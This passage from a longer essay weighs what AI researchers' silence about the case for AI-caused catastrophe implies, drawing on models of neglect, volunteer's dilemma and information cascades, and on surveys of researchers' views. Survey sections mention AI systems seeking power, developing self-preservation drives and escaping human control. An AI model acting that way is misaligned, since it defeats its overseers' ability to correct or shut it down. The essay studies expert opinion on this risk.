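If researchers read whatever happens to reach them in a quiet week, regardless of whether it is sound, they might read one in ten sound arguments and one in ten unsound ones. They would then pass over 90 per cent of each kind, so the likelihood ratio of being passed over would be 1. An outsider who learns that researchers passed over an argument should therefore not change their credence that it is sound.

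An outsider usually can't tell that this is what happened. Hendricks and colleagues model the same difficulty with shoppers who see how many people bought a product but not how many looked at it and decided against it. Low sales may mean that few people like the product or that few have looked at it. A field of experts can be treated as a single reader who reads a tenth of all arguments, then takes up 80 per cent of the sound ones and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. A sound argument would then meet with silence 92 per cent of the time and an unsound one 99.5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.92, about the same as in the inattentive field described earlier, and silence is evidence of weakness only because somebody may have read the argument.

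Being passed over is more informative when researchers are more likely to read sound arguments than unsound ones. If they read half of the sound arguments and a tenth of the unsound ones, they pass over 50 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio of being passed over is then 0.56, which lowers a 30 per cent credence that an argument is sound to 19 per cent. Screening can also favour unsound arguments. If researchers avoid unfamiliar ideas, and the sound arguments in some area happen to be the unfamiliar ones, they might read a tenth of the sound arguments and a fifth of the unsound ones. Being passed over would then be slight evidence that an argument is sound.

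An expert's decision not to read an argument tells an outsider something new only if the expert noticed a feature of that particular argument that the outsider would have missed. In the example, the decision shows that the expert put the chance of soundness below 3.3 per cent. But if the expert based that estimate only on knowing that most arguments for the end of the world have been bad, the decision adds nothing, because the outsider knows this too and has presumably allowed for it.

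Experts might notice such a feature quite quickly. Suppose a one-hour summary lets a researcher recognise 80 per cent of sound arguments as promising, but also makes 10 per cent of unsound ones look promising. Even if the researcher initially gives an argument only a 1 per cent chance of being sound, the summary is worth reading. About one argument in nine will look promising, and those will have a 7.5 per cent chance of being sound, which is enough to justify the full 10 hours. After subtracting all the reading time, the researcher gains about 20 minutes on average.

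If AI researchers had given the catastrophe argument a one-hour test, their silence would be strong evidence against it. An argument that fails the test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, nearly as low as the figure for a field that reads everything. A sceptic therefore needs to claim only that many experts gave the argument an hour and that an hour is long enough for an expert to judge it, not that thousands studied it closely. But an hour may not be long enough for an argument that depends on several disciplines.

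### How neglect feeds on itself

People also take hints from one another about what is worth reading. Hendricks and colleagues work out what happens when many people come across a product in turn, see how many others have bought it, and decide whether to pay the cost of examining it. In the long run, people always end up ignoring a bad product. A good one either becomes known as good or has a run of bad luck early on, after which nobody thinks it worth examining. The probability that people end up ignoring a good product is

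(odds against it at the start) / (odds against it at which everyone stops looking)

Suppose researchers start out thinking an argument has a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and stop reading it once that chance falls to 2 per cent. The odds against it have then risen from 9:1 to 49:1, so a sound argument has a 9/49, or 18 per cent, chance of ending up ignored, while an unsound one is certain to be ignored eventually. The likelihood ratio of permanent neglect is therefore 0.18, which would bring an outsider who also started at 10 per cent down to 2 per cent.

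That is the level at which the researchers stopped reading. Once they stop, their silence provides no new information, so another fifty years of it would be no reason to lower the estimate further. If the researchers had started at 1 per cent, they would never have read the argument. They would have been silent whether or not it was sound, so the likelihood ratio of their silence would be 1. Silence can therefore be strong evidence against an argument or no evidence at all, depending on how likely the field thought the argument was to be sound before anyone read it.

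Hendricks and colleagues tested the model on data from an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, who set up an online market with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices, and the share of listeners in this group who downloaded a song served as a measure of its quality. The others were divided among eight separate copies of the market, with about 700 visitors each, and could see how often earlier visitors to their own copy had downloaded each song.

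The best song by this measure attracted between 18 and 30 per cent of later visitors in five of the eight markets, but only 2.5 and 3.5 per cent in two others. Hendricks and colleagues estimate that the best song had a 49.7 per cent chance of being ignored, and the worst song a 95.6 per cent chance. Neglect is therefore some evidence that a song is bad. The likelihood ratio between the best and the worst song is about 0.52, so neglect would lower a 30 per cent credence that a song is the best rather than the worst to 18 per cent.

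Part of the effect came from the page layout, which put the most downloaded songs at the top. When the experimenters shuffled the list, the pattern was harder to detect. Listening to a song also takes only a few minutes, and anyone can tell whether they like it. A long argument takes researchers much more time and effort to evaluate, and they may still be unsure of its quality afterwards, so good arguments probably gain recognition less easily than good songs.

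### Waiting for somebody else to read it

If a respected researcher reads an argument carefully and publishes a reliable verdict, the rest of the field can skip evaluating it. Each researcher therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game with this structure, the volunteer's dilemma. *Let George Do It* illustrates it with a hazard that nobody reports because everybody believes someone else will. Suppose there are n researchers, and each gains a benefit b if at least one of them reads the argument. Reading it takes time that the reader values at c, which is less than b. Each researcher would rather read it than have nobody read it, but would most like somebody else to read it.

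Suppose also that the researchers are alike, cannot coordinate, and each leave the argument unread with probability q. A researcher who reads is certain to end up with b − c. A researcher who doesn't read gets b unless all n − 1 of the others also leave it unread, so the expected payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, since otherwise everyone would choose the better option. Therefore

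c = b × qⁿ⁻¹, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody reads the argument is qⁿ, which equals

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If reading costs half of what the verdict is worth, the results are:

| Number of researchers | Chance that a given researcher reads | Chance that nobody reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 3 | 29 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 10 | 7 per cent | 46 per cent |
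| 100 | 0.7 per cent | 49.7 per cent |

An argument is more likely to go unread among a hundred people than among two, because each of the hundred knows that ninety-nine others could read it, and they hold back enough to outweigh their greater number. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same game, the volunteer's dilemma, to passers-by who could rescue an injured person. As the crowd grows, the chance that anyone helps falls toward 1 minus the ratio of cost to benefit.

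This limits what can be inferred from silence. Suppose anyone who reads the argument speaks up if it is sound and stays silent if it is unsound. Two researchers would stay silent about a sound argument 25 per cent of the time, and a hundred would do so 49.7 per cent of the time. Since both groups would always stay silent about an unsound argument, the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.25 for two researchers and about 0.5 for a hundred. The larger group's silence is therefore weaker evidence that the argument is unsound.

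*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) varied group size in the laboratory and found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, larger groups did not end up without a volunteer more often. People in large groups apparently volunteer more than the equilibrium predicts, so the last column of the table is probably too pessimistic.

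A volunteer in such an experiment only has to choose an option, and the benefit is certain. Someone who evaluates a difficult argument may spend a week on it and still not know whether it is sound. Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models people who can each try to check a claim, without being sure of success, and who share what they find with their contacts. When people have more contacts, each makes less effort but can learn from more of the others. On the whole, this leaves them better informed if the claim is easy to check, but worse informed if checking it usually takes a lot of effort. The result is purely theoretical, and Ginzburg is concerned with voters and political facts, but the catastrophe argument looks much more like a claim that takes a lot of effort to check.

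The dilemma disappears if everyone knows whose job it is to read the argument. When a journal editor sends a paper out for review, two or three qualified referees have to reach a verdict and can't assume that somebody else will read it. Nobody in particular has to answer a book or a long blog post, because it is addressed to everybody. This supports Cowen's advice to submit the case for AI risk to journals, although an editor can still reject a paper without sending it to referees.

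### Copying other people's neglect

Researchers who do form an impression of an argument may set it aside because of what their colleagues did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Because no referee can judge quality perfectly, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting the paper again. A referee at a third journal who hears about both rejections is even more likely to reject it.

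An information cascade begins when people find it reasonable to follow those before them whatever their own information suggests. Suppose an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each researcher forms a first impression that is right 70 per cent of the time. They decide one after another whether to pursue it, and they can see one another's decisions but not the impressions behind them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain such a sequence with characters called Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan:

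1. Ann's impression is unfavourable, so she passes over the argument.
2. Bob sees this. If his impression is also unfavourable, he passes too. If it is favourable, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Bob passes. Carol can infer that Ann's impression was unfavourable and that Bob's probably was. Even a favourable impression of her own would not outweigh that, so she passes whatever she thinks.
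4. Dan realises that Carol would have passed in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was and also passes, as does everyone after him.

If researchers' impressions are 70 per cent accurate, the whole field ends up passing over a sound argument about 25 per cent of the time and an unsound one about 75 per cent of the time. An outsider who was 50 per cent confident that an argument was sound, and then saw a thousand researchers pass over it, should therefore lower that confidence to 25 per cent. A single researcher's unfavourable impression would have lowered it to 30 per cent. Because the thousand researchers copy one another, they provide less evidence than two independent unfavourable impressions, which would have lowered it to 16 per cent.

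If the first person to decide is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows immediately, and the field's behaviour reflects one person's impression. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to their elders. AI researchers had no such rule, and if many of them took Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as an informed verdict, their silence afterwards should count as little more than a repetition of Ng's opinion.

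Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in one knows that it rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of public information can end it, even after thousands of people have joined. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a possible example: farmers in Iowa took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and later adopted it almost everywhere. Their long neglect of the seed was a poor guide to its value, even though their income depended on which seed they chose.

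The theory fits expert silence imperfectly, because Bob can see that Ann has passed, but researchers seldom announce that they have decided not to read something. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck studied the case in which nobody can see decisions not to act. They put 195 people into groups of 3, 10 or 19 and asked them to judge whether a project was good. Each person had a private clue that was right 70 per cent of the time and knew how many earlier members of the group had invested, but not how many had declined or how many had come before them.

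Someone in this position who has a favourable clue and sees no investments should still invest. The lack of investments may only mean that they are near the front of the queue. In a group of 10, seeing no investments has a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than a single unfavourable clue. Combined with a favourable clue, it leaves the odds just above even. In groups of three, 71 per cent of participants made the right choice, but only 46 per cent invested in this situation in groups of 10, and only 41 per cent in groups of 19. Most participants in the larger groups therefore treated the absence of investors as worse news than it was. The mistake barely reduced their expected earnings, because the odds were so close to even. Still, these participants knew the rules of the game and the accuracy of the clues, whereas a newcomer who hears that experts have ignored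 an argument has much less information.

Researchers also know roughly how long the catastrophe argument has been around. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012) models people who again see only the decisions to act, but who know how much time has passed. The longer nobody acts, the likelier it is that somebody had the chance and declined, so silence gradually becomes stronger evidence. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists have dropped a new idea because they reasonably assumed that others must have thought of it before. In their model, people always learn the truth eventually if some of them have private evidence strong enough to override any amount of silence. Otherwise, a good idea may stay neglected for ever.

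In Herrera and Hörner's model, scientists get their private evidence without having to work for it. If getting that evidence takes ten hours of reading, fewer people will have any, and people will rely more on what others seem to have done.

### Whether high stakes should change the decision

So even when each researcher reasonably ignores the argument, outsiders can be wrong to conclude much from that. The strongest objection is that 300 hours is an absurdly low value to put on learning that humanity is in danger, so people should read an argument about human extinction even when it is very unlikely to be sound.

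The formula supports this up to a point. A researcher who gives the argument a 1 per cent chance of being right breaks even when V is 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Anyone who would give up more than 1,000 hours to learn that the danger was real should read the argument. The case for reading it is stronger for the field as a whole. Even if each of a hundred researchers has an expected gain of only 3 hours, their combined expected gain is 300 hours, from a verdict that takes one person 10 hours to reach.

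But other arguments have high stakes too. A well-known scientist who received 200 warnings of disaster a year and spent 10 hours on each would have no time for anything else. Someone making a bad argument can also claim higher stakes without doing any more work, so a researcher who became more willing to read an argument as the claimed disaster got bigger would end up reading the most extravagant ones. And V measures the difference that the reader could make after being persuaded. A specialist in medical imaging might believe every word of the argument and have no idea how to help.

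These replies work better for an individual than for a profession. A field with thousands of members could easily spare a few people to sort through such warnings, and funding bodies could pay them to do it.

High stakes give researchers a reason to read an argument, but they don't show that anyone read it. Sceptics sometimes strengthen the inference by assuming that capable people must have looked into such an important subject and, since they said nothing, must have found nothing of value. Researchers may have read the argument and been unimpressed, or they may have neglected something they should have read. Curiosity makes the first possibility more plausible than the formula implies, because people read plenty of things that aren't worth the time. If each of 1,000 researchers had a 0.5 per cent chance of reading the argument in any given year, we would expect about a hundred readings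 in twenty years. The silence of a hundred readers would be worth taking seriously, unless most of them had a reason to keep their opinion to themselves.

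## What surveys show about AI researchers' silence

Researchers who have never publicly discussed the catastrophe argument will sometimes answer anonymous questions about it. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers this way since 2023, and the two best-known results look contradictory. In one survey, about 3 per cent of researchers named extinction or a similar disaster as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, half put the chance of such a disaster at 5 per cent or more.

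### Naming one worry

The 3 per cent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group at University College London that studies science and its effects on society. The group collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024 and emailed 99,516 of their authors, picked at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the group analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

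One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will share human values and stay under human control, had 4.0 per cent. Existential risk had 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

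Three smaller categories are also close to the catastrophe argument: advanced AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). With the first two, they total 12 per cent. That is an upper limit, since the same answer can appear in several categories and some of these answers have little to do with extinction. For example, the team counts "I think the most interesting one is AGI" as a worry about advanced AI.

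Some respondents used the space to reject the idea. One wrote that they worried about people using far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence. Another complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". A search of the journals would probably have missed these opinions. They are clearly unfavourable, but we can't tell from a sentence or two whether the writer had examined the argument or dismissed it without examining it.

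O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

### From "not named" to "not concerned"

That answer doesn't follow from the data. People can be very worried about extinction and slightly more worried about something else, and a question that allows only one answer records only the greater worry. With about fifty categories, the responses were also bound to be spread thinly. The average category received under 3 per cent, so existential risk was slightly above average.

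The UCL survey shows how much a single open question misses. When the team asked directly, a large majority of researchers said they worried that AI would harm some people more than others, yet only 3.8 per cent of the open answers mentioned inequality. When researchers could tick harms on a list, the use of data without consent was among their top three, but only 4.0 per cent of the open answers mentioned privacy and 1.1 per cent mentioned training data. The low figures for the open answers therefore don't show that researchers don't care about inequality or consent.

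Bayes' rule gives an idea of how little a researcher's failure to name a worry proves. Suppose that half of all researchers are seriously concerned about extinction, and that everyone who named it belongs to that half. Then 6.8 per cent of the concerned researchers named it. Learning that a researcher named something else lowers the probability that they are concerned from 50 per cent to 48. Even if the 12 per cent of all researchers in the related categories count as naming it, the probability falls only to 43 per cent.

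Karanam does add that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about alignment and control.

The open-ended question is better evidence about priorities. If most AI researchers privately expected a catastrophe, it would surely have come to mind more often than hype, which 5.1 per cent named. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Only about 5 per cent of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. So about half the sample accepted something like the argument's first premise, but very few of them gave its conclusion as their main worry. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most AI researchers secretly fear a catastrophe.

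### Asking for a probability

The other result comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey they ran in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offered $50, and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 responses.

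Most questions went to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey short. About half estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. A quarter answered the same question limited to the next hundred years, and their median was also 5 per cent. The remaining quarter estimated the probability that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would lead to the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent.

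Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction that way can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. The higher median must come from the wording, which probably brought a particular scenario to mind. Since the median can double when the question becomes narrower, it is only a rough guide to what researchers believe.

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 per cent among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5 per cent, and 58 per cent of respondents gave them at least 5 per cent. Still, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad.

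Journalists reported the 5 per cent as an expert estimate of the danger, but only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, adds that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 per cent. Grace offers this as evidence that activists had not inflated the result, and it is fairly good evidence. It also means that a person can arrive at 5 per cent without having examined the argument. Many of these researchers may have had no probability in mind until they filled in the survey, and then entered a number to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

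In another group's study, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI depended enormously on the format of the question. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were then asked for odds in the form "1 in X" put the risk nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5, and that many researchers gave 10 per cent or more. This is a good reply to the suggestion that researchers meant something tiny, but it doesn't show that they had a settled opinion.

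### Why the two pictures differ

Grace and colleagues also gave 1,345 of their respondents a list of eleven possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Their results can be compared with the open answers from UCL, though the categories match only roughly.

| Worry | Named in an open answer (UCL, 2024) | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern when asked (AI Impacts, 2023) |
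| --- | --- | --- |
| False information | 8.8 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 1.9 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Economic inequality | 3.8 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals | 3.4 per cent (existential risk) | more than 30 per cent |

Every worry is far more common in the right-hand column. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a direct question also picks up concerns that people seldom think about or have never put into words. The direct question has its own bias, because listing a danger suggests that somebody takes it seriously, and expressing concern takes no effort.

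The two surveys agree on the order. Misinformation is near the top of both, and catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked eleven problems by extreme concern. A researcher can think that false information is the more pressing problem and also put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, because these are answers to different questions.

Other answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues are similarly mixed. Seventy per cent of those asked said that society should give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49 per cent in 2016. But 55 per cent of another subset thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait they thought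 less likely than not. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on that trait, so respondents mildly disagreed with one of the premises.

Surveys by other groups are consistent with this. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who found that 41 per cent of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the proportion among the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This view is a reason to expect the danger later, or from a different kind of system, and people can hold it without having a view on whether AGI would be safe. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022, 36 per cent of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly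 cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as people with special access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty and the variety of their opinions. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

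Critics of the survey are right that knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to forecast human extinction, and Grace and colleagues say much the same in their paper. But the critics go too far when they say the survey left no room for other ways of thinking about risk, since it listed eleven problems, most of which had nothing to do with extinction. Grace and colleagues also published the very wide spread of answers. Newspapers that reduced it to a single figure of 5 per cent in their headlines deserve more of the blame.

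AI Impacts makes its own complaints about UCL's methods. Only 4 per cent of the people UCL invited ended up in the results, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts. UCL did not report trying to measure how respondents differed from non-respondents, it was unclear how the team had chosen whom to invite, and a fifth of the completed surveys seemed to be missing. Grace was writing about an earlier report of the UCL survey, and the 2026 paper answers some of these complaints. It explains the sampling and says that the team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked the consent box, which may explain the missing fifth.

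UCL reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started its survey. By the same measure, AI Impacts had a rate of about 18 per cent. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 5 per cent for UCL and 14 per cent for AI Impacts. AI Impacts probably had the higher rate because it paid people, but most of the researchers invited to each survey did not respond.

### Researchers who would not answer

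Not answering a survey is another form of silence, and outsiders usually don't know the reason for it. One exception is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the AI Impacts questions, declined to answer them, and gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Dietterich said that many of the questions were posed from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Respondents to some questions had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully, and thought it would be better to fund research on each risk and benefit.

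His point about the assumption applies to the broad question about long-run outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption and produced similar medians, so it can't explain the 5 per cent. His doubts about how carefully respondents had analysed the question are harder to answer, since so few of them had thought much about the subject.

Dietterich's refusal was considered, but an outsider can learn nothing from some others. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also received an invitation, and Scientific American reports that she didn't respond because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and his answers are in the data, but he later regretted responding because it asked about extinction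 without specifying how it would come about.

When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, it invited people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, out of tens of thousands. Two said their reasons included wanting to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve people are too few to show how common this motive is.

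Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at a public Harvard University event on AI and existential risk gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to nearly the same question before the discussion began.

The researchers averaged 16.2 per cent on that question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who choose to attend.

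The AI Impacts survey was better protected against self-selection, because its invitation did not mention risk and 95 per cent of the people who answered any question finished. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Even strong self-selection would leave a large minority who take that possibility seriously. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among all the researchers invited would be 41 per cent, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 32 per cent.

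The UCL result is about as robust. If people whose main worry is extinction had been half as likely to respond as others, their true share would be 6.6 per cent instead of 3.4. Non-response therefore can't explain the difference between the two surveys, which comes almost entirely from the different questions they asked.

### Unfamiliar and unconcerned

The much smaller survey by Field is more informative about why researchers are silent, because it measured how well they knew the ideas behind the catastrophe argument. Field mostly invited researchers with papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and the 111 respondents rated their knowledge of several concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

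The two figures for instrumental convergence that seemed to conflict measure different things. According to the body of the paper, 21 per cent of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, so the abstract's "had heard of" is a slip. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it. The table's 63 per cent combines the two lowest answers, so it doesn't show how many had never heard of the concept.

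Not knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is less damning than it sounds, since 43 per cent of respondents in the same survey had little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. Some researchers evidently accept the idea without knowing its name, as 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. However, a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and it is hard to see how anyone could have examined a modern version of the argument without coming across it.

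The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

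Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. But scepticism could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to spend ten hours reading about it, and so never learns the vocabulary. Field also had respondents read a short passage, and their opinions hardly changed. This is only slight evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause, because the reading took just a few minutes.

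A small group of respondents may also account for much of the correlation. About 9 per cent of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They know the concepts from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they averaged 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged about 1, that difference alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents.

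Refusals could have the same effect. If researchers who have studied the argument and think it worthless tend to decline surveys about it, as Dietterich did, most of the well-informed respondents will be worried ones. This could also affect the finding by Grace and colleagues that respondents who had thought more about the risks from AI gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

The unconcerned researchers in Field's sample had mostly not examined the argument in detail, so their silence does not reflect a judgment of it. Whether unfamiliarity causes unconcern or the reverse makes little difference to the inference from silence, though it would matter for predicting what these researchers would say if they did examine the argument.

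### Which kinds of silence are common

None of these teams reports how many respondents had read a full version of the catastrophe argument, so nobody can say exactly what share of researchers falls under each of the five kinds of silence. The surveys still support some rough estimates for 2023 and 2024.

Probably few AI researchers examined the argument carefully and then stayed silent. About one in ten respondents told Grace and colleagues that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, and some of those people have presumably written about the subject. Most of the others had at most read something occasionally or formed a general opinion. Few can have been entirely unaware of the argument by 2023, given the press coverage that spring, so the most common position was probably somewhere between never having encountered it in detail and having dismissed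 it without close examination.

Many researchers also took the conclusion seriously without saying so. Half of the 2,778 respondents, nearly 1,400 people, put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent or more, though hardly any AI researchers had written about it by then. These respondents hadn't necessarily accepted an argument for the risk, since a person who has read nothing on the subject can answer 5 per cent out of caution about a powerful new technology. But anyone who took researchers' silence to mean that they thought the risk negligible would have been wrong about half of the respondents.

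### After the surveys

AI researchers have become less silent since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September, leading AI researchers publicly backed a warning by Anthropic's Paul Christiano that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

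Newer survey results support the same conclusion. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents to a similar question from Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. People can also want slower progress because of concerns about jobs or misinformation. AI Impacts does not appear to have published its 2024 survey results, which would allow a comparison using the same questions.

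These events also make silence better evidence of disagreement than it was in 2012, though not very strong evidence. An AI researcher who worried about extinction in 2012 had few colleagues to join. An employee who did not sign the statement in July 2026 could have joined more than a thousand others, including some of the most senior people in the industry. But the statement also asked for a particular policy, and someone who accepts the danger may think the policy is a bad idea.

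## What experts concluded when they examined the arguments

If AI researchers said nothing about the catastrophe argument because they had privately judged it bad, then researchers who examine it when asked should mostly reject it. Since 2010 a journal editor, an interviewer and several survey teams have asked researchers to examine it, though none of them was trying to test the inference from silence.

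### The commentaries on Chalmers's paper

The editor solicited commentaries on Chalmers's paper about the intelligence explosion. In a reply to all 26, Chalmers roughly counted how many contributors thought an explosion likely. He also listed which of them were AI researchers, so readers can count those separately.

| Attitude to an intelligence explosion | Commentaries | By AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
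| Endorses the claim that it is likely | 4 | 3 |
| Leans that way, or discusses it sympathetically | 11 | 3 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 0 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 2 |

(The total is 25 because he left out one commentary, which was mainly about consciousness.)

Most of the people who examined the argument at an editor's request were at least open to it, including six of the eight AI researchers. If experts had been privately rejecting the argument, the table would show more rejections. But the commentators were not a random sample. Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel had been promoting similar ideas for years, and a professor who thought the subject silly could decline to write. The commentators also judged whether an intelligence explosion is likely, not whether it would be dangerous, and Kurzweil expects it to be wonderful.

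Chalmers, who was judging his own critics, said that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics among his commentators engaged with his arguments in detail. Three of the other four objected that human intelligence depends on something AI would lack: understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not define intelligence in a way that excludes these things, and that engineers could give an AI a body and a social environment.

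The three who engaged with the argument criticized different parts of it. Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, thought the brain might be too complex for anyone to emulate, which would undermine the first premise. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher, argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that mice, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so there is plenty of room for improvement within it.

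Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected to the third premise. Suppose each generation of AI improves on the last, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. The total improvement is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which stays below 2 however many generations there are. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every generation to beat the last by at least some fixed amount δ, so n generations add at least nδ, which grows without limit. This answers the logical objection, but it doesn't show whether real AI systems could keep improving by that much.

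McDermott also thought environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important topic, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Academics who think other topics matter more will usually be silent about the intelligence explosion, whatever they think of the argument for it. Chalmers replied that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet.

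### Agreeing with the conclusion and seeing little point in the argument

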